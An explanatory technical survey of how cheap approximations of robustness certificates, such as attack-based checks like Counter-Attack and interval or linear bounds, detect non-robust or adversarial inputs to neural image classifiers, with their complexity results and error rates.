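# Detecting non-robust inputs with cheap approximations of robustness certificates

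## Robustness certificates and the errors of a cheap check

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a scanned numeral or a type of road sign for a camera frame. Neural networks classify well on average, but with many of them, someone who knows the network can change the label of an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration up to a stated size changes the label of a given input.

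Computing such a proof exactly can take minutes or hours for a single image, which is too slow for most systems that have to answer immediately. Researchers therefore run a faster substitute calculation on each input and flag the input if the result does not indicate that it is robust. A flagged input can be sent to a slower and more robust model, sent to a person, or discarded. All the substitutes make mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on how the substitute approximates the proof.

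### Balls and boundaries

An input is a list of n numbers, such as the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image, and a perturbation is a list of changes to those numbers. Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the L∞ norm, which is the largest single change, and the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that is small in the L∞ norm can be much larger in the L2 norm. For example, shifting all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.55, whereas changing only one value by 0.55 makes both norms 0.55.

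The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x contains every input within distance ε of x. It is round under the L2 norm and cube-shaped under the L∞ norm. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255 for its main tests on small colour photographs, so each colour value can change by up to eight of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness.

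In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) call a classifier f locally robust at x, for a chosen norm and ε, if f(x') = f(x) for every x' in the ball of radius ε around x. Otherwise, x is non-robust. The boundary distance d(x), also called the robustness radius or input margin, is the distance from x to the nearest input that f labels differently. An input is non-robust exactly when d(x) ≤ ε, but d(x) is very hard to compute.

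Local robustness does not guarantee that the label is right. A network can label a 7 as a 1 and keep that label throughout the ball around it. If the radius ε is large enough, the ball around a 7 also contains genuine 1s, for which the label should change. Marro and Lombardi concede that a distance threshold is a crude approximation of human perception and defend it only for small ε.

### Why exact verification is slow

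Most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(z, 0), so it is either active and outputs z, or inactive and outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early exact verifier and applied it to prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. The verifier could handle these networks because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, but there is no guarantee that this will be possible for other networks.

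Katz and colleagues also claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding solutions would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. The claim was correct, but the proof had gaps. One half relied on guessing an offending input and running the network on it, without showing that such an input has a manageable number of digits. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this by guessing the state of each ReLU instead, which leaves a linear program that standard methods solve in polynomial time. They also found that the problem remains hard for networks with only one hidden layer and a single output.

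Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε of a given input is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, which is the version of the problem that matters for detection. Their proof converts 3SAT into this problem. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. The input has one coordinate per variable, all equal to ½, and ε is ½ under the L∞ norm, so the ball around the input is the cube of all points with coordinates between 0 and 1. A coordinate above ½ counts as true and any other as false. On inputs of fixed precision, ReLUs can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can evaluate the formula and return label 1 where it holds and label 0 elsewhere. The network is also made to return label 0 at the centre. An adversarial example for the centre then exists exactly when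 the formula has a solution, so a fast exact check would also solve 3SAT quickly.

This is a worst-case result, and practical classifiers, such as those for road signs, are not trained to encode logic puzzles. Still, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that verifying a network by listing every region on which it is linear is essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases do not all depend on finely tuned weights. It proves that, under another standard assumption, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network after independent random noise is added to each weight. Soltanalian states explicitly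 that the theorem is not a claim about typical trained networks.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the annual competition for verification tools, write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verification "remains an open problem". A typical task consists of one network, one image, one ε and a time limit. The rules cap each set of tasks at six hours, which the organisers illustrate with 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes or six of an hour. These are limits, not average running times, but they show the timescale on which the field works.

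The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, begins by computing a fast bound. If that bound is inconclusive, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as a certain ReLU being active or inactive, and bounds each case again. Much of exact verification is thus a fast check followed by a lot of splitting, and one way to get a fast check is to stop before the splitting begins.

Even exact verdicts can depend on the software, because two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can disagree about the label of an input extremely close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues make the verdicts reproducible by using one reference program throughout, but the verdicts still depend on that program.

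### Non-robust inputs and adversarial examples

People often confuse detecting non-robust inputs with detecting adversarial examples. An input is non-robust if the classifier gives some nearby point a different label, so non-robustness depends on the input and the classifier. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, which is a fact about the input's history. An unaltered photograph that lies near the decision boundary is therefore non-robust but not adversarial.

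A check that flags every non-robust input also detects adversarial examples, because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker starts from x and finds an x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ f(x). Then x is a point within ε of x' that has a different label, which makes x' non-robust by definition. The check will therefore flag x', even though the defender never sees x and may not know how the attacker made x'. Marro and Lombardi base a detection guarantee on this argument.

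The guarantee covers only attacks of size up to ε. An attacker who can make larger changes can look for a point in the wrong region that is more than ε from its boundary, and even a perfect check will pass it. In the worst case, this search is harder than an ordinary attack. The guarantee also depends on the norm. An L∞ check with radius ε covers all L2 attacks of size ε, because the largest change to any single value is never greater than the L2 length of the whole change. But an L2 check with radius ε covers L∞ attacks only up to size ε/√n, where n is the number of input values. For 3,072 colour values, this is about ε/55.

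A check that catches every attack within ε must also flag every clean input within ε of the decision boundary, so a flagged input is not necessarily an attack. The number of clean inputs flagged depends on the classifier. Marro and Lombardi note that the flagging rate would be zero for a model that is robust everywhere and 100% for one that is robust nowhere. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example with handwritten digits in which at most 48% of the clean inputs can be robust, so even a perfect check would have to flag at least 52% of them.

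### Bounds, attacks and scores

A check can make two kinds of error. A miss is a non-robust or adversarial input that the check lets through, and a false alarm is an input that it flags wrongly. Whether a flag is wrong depends on what the check is meant to find. Flagging the clean photograph near the boundary is correct if the goal is to find non-robust inputs, but it is a false alarm if the goal is to find attacks.

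Some checks compute a lower bound on the boundary distance d(x) and pass the input only if the bound is greater than ε. Many instead bound how far the predicted label's lead over its rivals can fall anywhere in the ball, and pass the input if the lead stays positive. Both approaches replace the exact problem with an easier one, called a relaxation. The relaxation is sound, meaning that it never certifies a non-robust input, so the check has no misses. It raises a false alarm whenever the true distance is greater than ε but the bound is too loose to prove it. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) applies this to detection. The method encloses all the outputs that the ball can produce in a larger convex region and passes the input only if the label is constant over that region. By the symmetry argument, the detector has "zero false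 negatives" on adversarial examples within ε, though it may also flag some inputs that are not adversarial.

A heuristic attack makes the opposite kind of error. It searches the ball for a point with a different label. If it finds one, the input is certainly non-robust, and the distance to that point is an upper bound on d(x). The attack therefore never flags a robust input as non-robust, but it can fail to flag a non-robust one. When it finds no such point, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. The failed search alone doesn't show how likely a miss is.

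Marro and Lombardi point out that a lower bound and an attack can be combined. The input is robust if the lower bound exceeds ε, and non-robust if the attack succeeds. If neither happens, the input is undecided, and a cautious system flags it.

Some scores tend to be low near the decision boundary but do not bound the distance to it. The most common example is the logit margin, the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest output scores. It takes almost no computation, but the same threshold can flag robust inputs and pass non-robust ones. Suppose ε = 1. Around input A the margin is 1 and falls by 10 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 0.1 away and A is non-robust. Around input B the margin is 0.5 but falls by 0.1 per unit, so the boundary is 5 away and B is robust. A threshold of 0.75 flags B and passes A, and no other threshold gets both right because the score ranks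 them in the wrong order. Whether real networks rank their inputs like this is an empirical question, and for some robustly trained networks the ranking is fairly good.

### A network with two ReLUs

A toy classifier with a single input shows the errors in figures. Let

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

and let the label be A where m(x) is positive and B elsewhere. The two ReLUs together produce |x|, so m(x) is simply 1.5 − |x|, a tent with its peak at 0. The boundary lies at 1.5 and −1.5. The input x = 0 therefore has boundary distance 1.5. It is robust for ε = 1 and non-robust for ε = 2.

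When ε = 1, x ranges from −1 to 1 and the true minimum of m is 0.5. Interval bounds, the crudest sound method, track the lowest and highest value of each ReLU separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting the highest value of each gives a bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because the bound is negative, the check flags the input even though it is robust. The error arises because interval arithmetic does not account for the two ReLUs sharing an input. Both could equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. In general, the bound at x = 0 is 1.5 − 2ε, which certifies the input only for ε below 0.75, half the true distance.

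A linear relaxation keeps that fact. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the two lines are added, x cancels and leaves 1. So m(x) ≥ 0.5, which is the true minimum, and there is no false alarm. Splitting the range at zero also removes the false alarm. On the half where x is positive, the second ReLU is zero and interval bounds give 0.5. The other half is the same by symmetry. Splitting takes two calculations instead of one, and this is the doubling that leads to 2ⁿ.

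Now let ε = 2. The true minimum is −0.5, at either end of the range, so the input is non-robust and both bounding methods flag it. A gradient attack may miss it. The attack starts at x = 0, computes the slope of m and steps in the direction that lowers m. ReLU has no slope at 0, so software has to assign one, commonly ReLU'(0) = 0. The slope of m at 0 is then 0, and the attack never moves. Assigning another value would not help, because the contributions of the two ReLUs cancel. The attack finds no adversarial example, even though every point beyond 1.5 is one. An attack started at 0.01 would have found one.

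| Method at x = 0 | ε = 1 (robust) | ε = 2 (non-robust) |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum of m | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Interval bounds | −0.5, false alarm | −2.5, correct flag |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5, correct pass | −0.5, correct flag |
| Gradient attack from 0 | finds nothing, correct pass | finds nothing, miss |

This example makes the linear relaxation look better than it is. Soltanalian observes that the same pair of ReLUs, applied to differences between inputs, encodes maximum cut, a famous hard problem. Each node of a graph gets a coordinate between 0 and 1, and each edge contributes ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The maximum of the sum over all edges is the size of the graph's largest cut, the greatest number of edges that can run between two groups of nodes. For a triangle it is 2, since at least one edge always stays inside a group. If m is 2.5 minus the triangle's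 sum, the input is the centre of the cube and ε = ½, then the true minimum of m is 0.5 and the input is robust. But the relaxation bounds each ReLU separately, which gives an upper bound of 1 for every edge and 3 for the sum. The lower bound on m is then −0.5, so the check wrongly flags the input as non-robust. Three input coordinates are enough to produce this error, and in deep networks the slack can build up from layer to layer.

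### Rare attacks and swapped names

Error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how common attacks are. Suppose that ten of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and that a check catches all ten while flagging 5% of clean inputs. It would raise about 500 false flags, so only about one flag in 51 would be an attack. To reduce the false flags to ten, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A closer approximation of the certificate may not achieve this, because even an exact check flags clean inputs near the boundary. If a classifier were non-robust on 52% of its clean inputs, as in the digit example, a perfect check would flag about 5,200 clean inputs along with the ten attacks.

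The same 5% false-positive rate can be acceptable for finding non-robust inputs. If 3,000 of the 10,000 inputs are non-robust, and the check catches 95% of them and flags 5% of the robust ones, it makes 2,850 correct flags and 350 false ones, so 89% of the flags are correct. Ngnawé and colleagues report their detectors' results in roughly these terms, as the share of robust inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the non-robust ones. A detector that does well on this measure may still be poor at detecting attacks.

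Papers also define false positives and false negatives differently. Marro and Lombardi call a flagged input a positive, so a robust input that the check flags is a false positive, and sound lower bounds produce no false negatives. Maleki and Adibi call a certified input a positive, so the same robust input is a false negative, and sound bounds produce no false positives. Both usages are consistent, but a reader who applies Marro and Lombardi's definition to Maleki and Adibi's results will conclude that sound bounds miss attacks, when they actually flag too many inputs.

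## Counter-Attack: using an attack in place of exact verification

A successful attack proves that an input is non-robust, so Marro and Lombardi built a run-time check out of attacks and named it Counter-Attack. The check runs an untargeted attack on each incoming input x, searching for the nearest point whose label differs from f(x). If the attack returns a point within distance ε of x, the system flags x. Otherwise it outputs f(x). A miss is a non-robust input that the check passes, and a false alarm is a robust input that it flags.

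The check's accuracy depends on the attack. An exact attack always returns the nearest differently labelled point, so it measures the boundary distance d(x) correctly and the check makes no errors. With a heuristic attack, the check still never flags a robust input, but it misses any non-robust input whose measured distance exceeds ε.

### The guarantee with an exact attack

With an exact attack, the check flags every adversarial example within ε of its starting point, by the symmetry argument. This is Theorem 4.1 in Marro and Lombardi, but the printed theorem is about attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε, when it should be about attacks with a radius of at most ε. For example, suppose a classifier with a single input changes its label from A to B at 1, ε is 0.5 and the attacker starts from 0. An attacker with a radius of 2 can move to 2, which has label B and is 1 away from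 the boundary, so even the exact check passes it. The proof in the appendix covers only adversarial examples at most ε from the starting point, and according to a later remark, evasion is impossible for radii up to ε. The corollary about other norms contains the same misprint.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker gains nothing from a flag. If a clean image is 1.4ε from the boundary, an attacker can move it 0.5ε closer, and the exact check will flag the result. An attacker who only wants the system to reject legitimate inputs can therefore exploit the check.

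### How hard the exact check is to evade

Running the exact check is as hard as attacking the classifier, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks. To evade the check, an attacker with a radius ε' greater than ε needs a point x' within ε' of x that has a wrong label and passes the check, which requires every point within ε of x' to have the same label as x'. The attacker must therefore solve a problem of the form "is there an x' such that for all x'' nearby, the label stays the same?", and even confirming that a proposed x' works requires solving a hard problem.

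Questions of this "there is … such that for all …" form make up a complexity class called Σ₂P. Under a standard conjecture, even a machine that solved NP problems instantly could not solve the hardest of them efficiently. Marro and Lombardi proved that evading the exact check is Σ₂P-complete, which means it is one of these hardest problems.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some setting of one group of variables in a logical formula makes the formula false for every setting of a second group. Each input coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and encodes one variable from each group. The half containing the coordinate gives the first variable, and the quarter within that half gives the second. When the attacker picks x', the halves containing its coordinates fix the first group. Because the radius of the check is between ¼ and ½, the ball around x' reaches both quarters of each of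 those halves, so it contains every setting of the second group. The network gives x' and its whole ball the wrong label exactly when the formula is false for all of those settings.

In this construction the attacker's radius is ½, less than twice the radius of the check. Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy in practice when ε' is much larger than ε. The result also concerns the worst case and does not show that evasion is hard for a typical trained network.

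Robust training has the same two-part form, because the problem is to decide whether there are allowed parameters for which every point in the ball around x keeps its label. Marro and Lombardi proved that this is Σ₂P-complete even for a single input. The parameters must be restricted because a network whose weights are all zero gives every input the same label and is trivially robust. (The formula printed with this theorem also mistakenly joins the two conditions with "implies", so any disallowed parameters would satisfy it, whereas the proof requires both conditions to hold.) In the worst case, then, a defender has a harder problem than the attacker when training a robust classifier, but an easier one when running the exact check.

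*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places several other security questions in the same class. One is whether there is a single trigger pattern that works on every input. This question is Σ₂P-complete for quantised networks, which use numbers of limited precision, but its hardness for real-valued networks is still unknown. Marro and Lombardi prove their theorems for fixed-precision inputs, which include ordinary image files.

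Replacing exact verification with a fast heuristic attack loses this protection. A classifier combined with a polynomial-time check is itself a polynomial-time classifier, and Marro and Lombardi show that attacking any such classifier is in NP. The attacker only needs to find a wrongly labelled point on which the defender's attack fails, and can test each candidate by running that attack.

### Seven attacks against an exact solver

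The heuristic version therefore needs experimental support. Marro and Lombardi point out that the check requires only the distance to the boundary, not the nearest point itself. The attack's usefulness depends on how predictably it overestimates that distance. If it always overestimated by 10%, the defender could divide by 1.1, and the attack would work as well as an exact one.

The pool consists of seven attacks, all run under the L∞ norm. The simplest adds uniform random noise. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction given by the gradient's sign, while the Basic Iterative Method and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps to the boundary of that approximation. The Carlini & Wagner attack minimises a combination of distance and classification score, and the Brendel & Bethge attack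 starts from a misclassified point and follows the boundary towards the original image. For each image, the pool's distance is the shortest that any of the seven attacks finds.

MIPVerify, the solver from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), provided the true distances. It describes the network with linear equations and inequalities, plus yes-or-no variables that record which ReLUs are active, and then searches for the nearest differently labelled point. Across the networks in that paper, it found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did.

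Marro and Lombardi sampled about 2,300 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). After removing those on which the solver crashed, they kept 2,241 from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. They used three network designs per dataset and trained each in three ways: normally, on attacked images (adversarial training), and on attacked images with extra steps that make the ReLUs easier to verify. The resulting 18 networks have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters.

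The whole process, including test runs and the attacks in their slower "strong" settings, took about 45,000 core-hours (hours of running one processor core), or a little over one core-hour per image-network pair. A faster "balanced" pool runs the same attacks with far fewer steps. It took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a graphics card, or roughly 0.7 seconds per pair. That is an average over a large job, so a single image processed alone could take longer.

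| | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| Cases with error below 1/255 | 79.81% | 77.78% | 98.40% | 98.74% |
| R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

R² is the share of the variation in distance that a straight-line fit accounts for, and equals 1 if all points lie exactly on the line. An error of 1/255 is one colour step in an ordinary image file. The strong settings gain little from their extra computation, and on CIFAR-10 the balanced pool is slightly closer to the true distances.

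The strong pool's overestimate varies widely between networks, from 0.26% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.76% on one MNIST network. For all six designs, it is larger after adversarial training than after normal training. Marro and Lombardi present Counter-Attack as a complement to robust training, so defenders would often use it on the kind of network where the attacks are less accurate.

### Smaller pools and fewer model calls

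Running seven attacks on every input takes a lot of computation, so Marro and Lombardi also tested smaller pools. On MNIST with the strong settings, PGD alone overestimates the distance by 10.98%. Adding Carlini & Wagner reduces this to 7.99%, and adding Brendel & Bethge reduces it to 4.71%. Adding the other four attacks only reduces it to 4.09%, and random noise and FGSM contribute nothing measurable to this last reduction.

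An attack can be inaccurate on average and still improve the pool, because the pool keeps only the shortest distance for each image. With the balanced settings on CIFAR-10, the Brendel & Bethge attack alone overestimates the distance by 50.64%, but removing it doubles the pool's overestimate from 2.04% to 4.08%. On some images, it must therefore find much nearer points than the other attacks do.

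In a further test, Marro and Lombardi limited each attack to about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 calls to the network. They left out Brendel & Bethge and Carlini & Wagner, whose number of calls depends on how many images they process together. Of the remaining five attacks, they single out DeepFool for giving adequate results with very few calls. Its accuracy varies by dataset, and even with a generous limit, DeepFool alone overestimates distances by 6.11% on CIFAR-10 and 21.59% on MNIST. An attack's average distance in this test can rise even when the attack has improved, because with more calls it may succeed on images with large distances where it previously found nothing.

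### Why a high R² is not a miss rate

R² describes how well a line fits the distances over the whole sample, whereas the check compares each distance with one threshold. Suppose that threshold is 0.05, the ε for which Marro and Lombardi trained their robust MNIST networks. An input with a true distance of 0.049 is then non-robust. If the attack overestimates that distance by 4.1%, close to the MNIST average, it returns 0.051 and the check wrongly passes the input, even though an error of 0.002 barely affects R².

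Even a perfect R² doesn't determine the miss rate. Suppose the attack overestimates every distance by exactly 4.09%, so that R² is 1. The check then misses all inputs with true distances between about 0.048 and 0.050. If 10,000 inputs have distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, it misses about 196 of the 5,000 non-robust ones, or 3.9%. If all the non-robust inputs lay between 0.0485 and 0.050, it would miss every one.

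The defender can compensate by raising the threshold for measured distances by 5%, to 0.0525, while still treating 0.050 as the true limit.

| True distance | Measured distance | Threshold 0.050 | Threshold 0.0525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 (non-robust) | 0.051 | miss | correct flag |
| 0.051 (robust) | 0.052 | correct pass | false alarm |
| 0.049 (non-robust) | 0.0533 | miss | miss |

The higher threshold catches every non-robust input whose distance the attack overestimates by 5% or less. It also flags some robust inputs with true distances between 0.050 and 0.0525, but none beyond 0.0525, because the measured distance is never shorter than the true one. A measured distance of 0.050 or less still proves that an input is non-robust, but an input measured between the two thresholds might be robust, so a system could treat the two cases differently.

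In the last row, the attack overestimates by 8.76%, the average for the worst MNIST network. A 5% allowance is too small there, but a larger one would cause more false alarms on networks where the attacks are accurate, so the allowance has to be chosen for each network.

The spread of the errors matters as well as their average. If the true distances have a standard deviation of 0.03, an R² of 0.992 leaves errors around the fitted line with a standard deviation of about 0.0027, or 5% of the threshold. A single correction factor cannot remove these errors, because they differ from input to input.

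An attack can have a high R² and still estimate distances inaccurately. Among the individual attacks on CIFAR-10, uniform noise with the strong settings has an R² of 0.910 but overestimates distances by 1,207% on average.

### Correcting distances with quantiles

Marro and Lombardi also tested a correction that takes the spread into account. It predicts the true distance as

α₁ · (measured distance) + α₀

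and flags the input if the prediction is at most ε. Ordinary regression would run this line through the middle of the data. Quantile regression instead chooses α₁ and α₀ so that a set share of the true distances falls below the line. At the 1% quantile, only about 1% of inputs have a true distance shorter than predicted, so the check is cautious. At the 99% quantile almost all do, which reduces false alarms and increases misses.

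They fitted the lines on four fifths of the images and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. The 18 networks and two pools gave 36 cases. In 35 of them, between 0.91% and 1.30% of the true distances for the test images fell below the line for the 1% quantile. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network with the balanced pool, where 4.14% did. The 99% line was less reliable, and for one MNIST network only 89.84% of the true distances fell below it.

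The 1% result comes closest to a miss rate. The check misses an input when the true distance is at most ε but the predicted distance is above ε, so it can miss only inputs whose true distance is shorter than predicted. Misses therefore make up at most about 1% of all inputs, whatever ε is. But the check can miss a much larger share of the non-robust inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, it can miss up to about 100, which is 3.3% of the non-robust inputs if there are 3,000 of them, but half if there are only 200.

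Marro and Lombardi measure errors at a particular ε by plotting the F1 score, which combines the share of non-robust inputs caught with the share of flags that are correct. The score does not separate misses from false alarms. It is 0.9 both for a check that misses 18% of the non-robust inputs but never flags a robust one, and for one that catches every non-robust input but has 18% of its flags wrong.

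Marro (2022) claimed in *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, a thesis containing an earlier version of this work, that the heuristic check "can reliably identify non-robust points". The later paper emphasises that attacks closely approximate the distance to the decision boundary, a narrower claim that the measurements support better.

### Small networks, clean images and unsettled cases

Both the measurements and the corrections require exact distances, which limited the networks the experiment could include. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for designs that balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish. Five of the six designs have a single hidden layer. The normally trained CIFAR-10 networks classify only 48% to 56% of images correctly, and those trained for easier verification classify only 32% to 37% correctly. The attacks and the solver may not agree as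 closely on deeper networks, where the defender would also have no exact distances for fitting a correction.

Even on these networks, the solver often failed to determine the exact distance within the time limit, which was two hours for the main run on each image. Marro and Lombardi excluded those cases, which made up on average 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 network, the solver solved only 56.32% of cases. If the inputs that are hard for the solver are also hard for the attacks, the published averages are too favourable. For instance, if the strong pool overestimated the distance by 20% on the unsolved CIFAR-10 cases, the average over all cases would be about 5.1% instead of 2.21%.

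Other researchers could narrow this uncertainty with the published data. The *UG100 Dataset* (2022) contains the adversarial examples and distances from all seven attacks and MIPVerify, along with the solver's bounds and running times. Where the solver did not find the exact distance, its lower bound limits how much the attack can have overestimated it. Marro and Lombardi also intended the dataset as a benchmark for new attacks, but little published work appears to use it this way.

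The solver's answers are probably sound here, though such software can be wrong. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), MIPVerify missed backdoors that exploit the details of computer arithmetic and wrongly verified 97% robust accuracy. Those networks were designed to make verifiers give wrong answers, whereas Marro and Lombardi used ordinary training. None of Marro and Lombardi's attacks found a point nearer than the solver's optimum, which could have happened if the solver had been making large errors.

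A greater limitation for detecting attacks is that all the images were clean. Many attacks stop just across the decision boundary, and the check should easily flag the resulting inputs because they are so close to it. But an attacker can go further, or look for points where the defender's attacks perform badly, and the experiment did not include such inputs. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) gives one reason to expect worse results on unusual inputs. Far from the training data, the gradients of the networks in that study were often close to zero, and FGSM estimated boundary distance much less accurately. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) trains networks to have known adversarial examples that are hidden from attacks. An attack-based check would presumably miss these, although such networks are unlikely to arise by accident.

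### Newer attacks on larger networks

Recent studies of minimum-distance attacks use networks of a more realistic size but have no exact distances for comparison. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) made the loss function, step sizes and other settings of one such attack adjustable. The tuned attack found smaller perturbations on 12 robust models, and they argue that attacks with fixed default settings tend to overstate models' robustness. Marro and Lombardi spent about three months choosing the strong settings for the Counter-Attack experiment by hand, so a defender who runs a standard attack with default settings should expect larger overestimates of the distance than the pools in that experiment produced.

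Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, studied combinations of attacks using 30 robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They limited each combination to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. An algorithm chose the attacks and divided the queries among them using 17 of the models, and the researchers then tested the combinations on the other 13.

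For each image, they used the shortest distance found by any attack in their full collection as the reference. They plotted the share of images still classified correctly against perturbation size, and scored each combination of attacks by how closely its curve approached the reference curve. Under the L∞ norm, the largest combination scored between 99.12% and 99.87% on the 13 test models, and the smallest scored at least 98.53%. Most of the benefit therefore comes with the first 4,000 queries. Similarly, Marro and Lombardi's balanced pool nearly matched the strong one.

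These scores do not measure how close the attacks came to the true boundary. If no attack in the collection finds the nearest adversarial example, the reference does not include it either, and a combination can score 100% while overestimating the distance. The scores also average over all perturbation sizes, so, like R², they do not give a miss rate at one threshold.

The comparison with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, suggests that such oversights are common. The 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test models under the L∞ norm and on 12 of 13 under the L2 norm. Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from ten perturbation sizes, which may account for part of the difference.

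Running thousands of queries per image is practical for an evaluator who tests a model once, but a live system would have to run them on every input. Ordinary classification takes one forward pass, so even the smallest of these combinations multiplies the number of passes by about 4,000.

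## Linear relaxations at run time, alone and in cascades

Unlike an attack, a sound linear relaxation flags every non-robust input, and it takes a fraction of a second on a small network. But it can also flag robust inputs, which this section calls false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the size of the network, on ε and, above all, on how the network was trained.

### From neuron ranges to a bound on the lead

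The calculation begins with the range of values that each neuron's ReLU can receive as the input moves within the ball. Under the L∞ norm, the range for a first-layer neuron is its value at x, plus or minus ε times the sum of its absolute weights. If the whole range has the same sign, the ReLU's state is fixed and the neuron is linear within the ball. Only neurons whose range includes both signs need a relaxation.

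Suppose the value z entering an undecided ReLU lies between ℓ = −1 and u = 3. Over this range, the ReLU's graph lies between two parallel lines, 0.75z + 0.75, which joins the graph's endpoints, and 0.75z. In general, the lines have slope u/(u − ℓ) and the vertical gap between them is −uℓ/(u − ℓ). The relaxed neuron can output anything between them, so at z = 0 it can output 0.75 where the real one outputs 0. Halving both ℓ and u halves this gap, which is one reason the bounds are tighter for small ε.

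The next step bounds the predicted label's lead over one rival. Working backwards from the output, the method takes the lower line for each undecided neuron whose output raises the lead and the upper line for each one whose output reduces it. The result is a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the ball is easy to compute:

lead ≥ L(x) − ε‖a‖₁ − S

L is the network with every undecided ReLU replaced by a line through the origin, a is the list of L's slopes with respect to the input values, and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. S is the total slack. If the neuron above reduces the lead by 2 for each unit of its output, it adds 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to S. The input is certified if the bound is positive for every rival label. For the tent-shaped network with two ReLUs at ε = 1, a is zero and S is 1, which gives the exact minimum of 0.5.

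The method also finds ranges for deeper neurons, layer by layer, treating each neuron as if it were an output. This step takes the most computation. In Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, it takes one pass through the network for every input value and another for every undecided neuron. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels therefore requires at least 784 passes, which a graphics card can run as a batch. Wong and Kolter call the calculation "completely infeasible" for the photographs in ImageNet.

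A check with a fixed ε evaluates the bound once for each rival label. Finding the largest certifiable radius, which is a lower bound on the boundary distance, requires repeating the calculation with different values of ε. Wong and Kolter needed five or six steps of Newton's method per image to find this radius.

### Interval, linear and semidefinite bounds

Interval bounds take little more computation than ordinary classification, but they lose accuracy with every layer. Wong and Kolter give an example with a random network that has two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. Within the ball, the first output actually lies between 1.81 and 1.85 and the second between −1.33 and −1.29, so the first exceeds the second by at least 3.10. The linear relaxation gives nearly the same ranges. Interval bounds allow the first output to fall to −11.68 and the second to rise to 11.48.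 This lowers the bound on the difference to −23.16, so they would flag an input that is far from the decision boundary.

Linear bounds can also be very loose. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) compares FastLin, a fast linear-bound tool, with its own slower method on three networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. FastLin took under two seconds per image, and the slower method was allowed 60. On a typical image, FastLin certified 69% of the slower method's radius on one network, 33% on another and only 3.5% on the third. The slower method's radius is itself a lower bound on the true distance, so FastLin's share of the true distance can't be higher than these percentages. On the four images where the slower method found the exact distance, FastLin certified between 0.8% and 15% of it.

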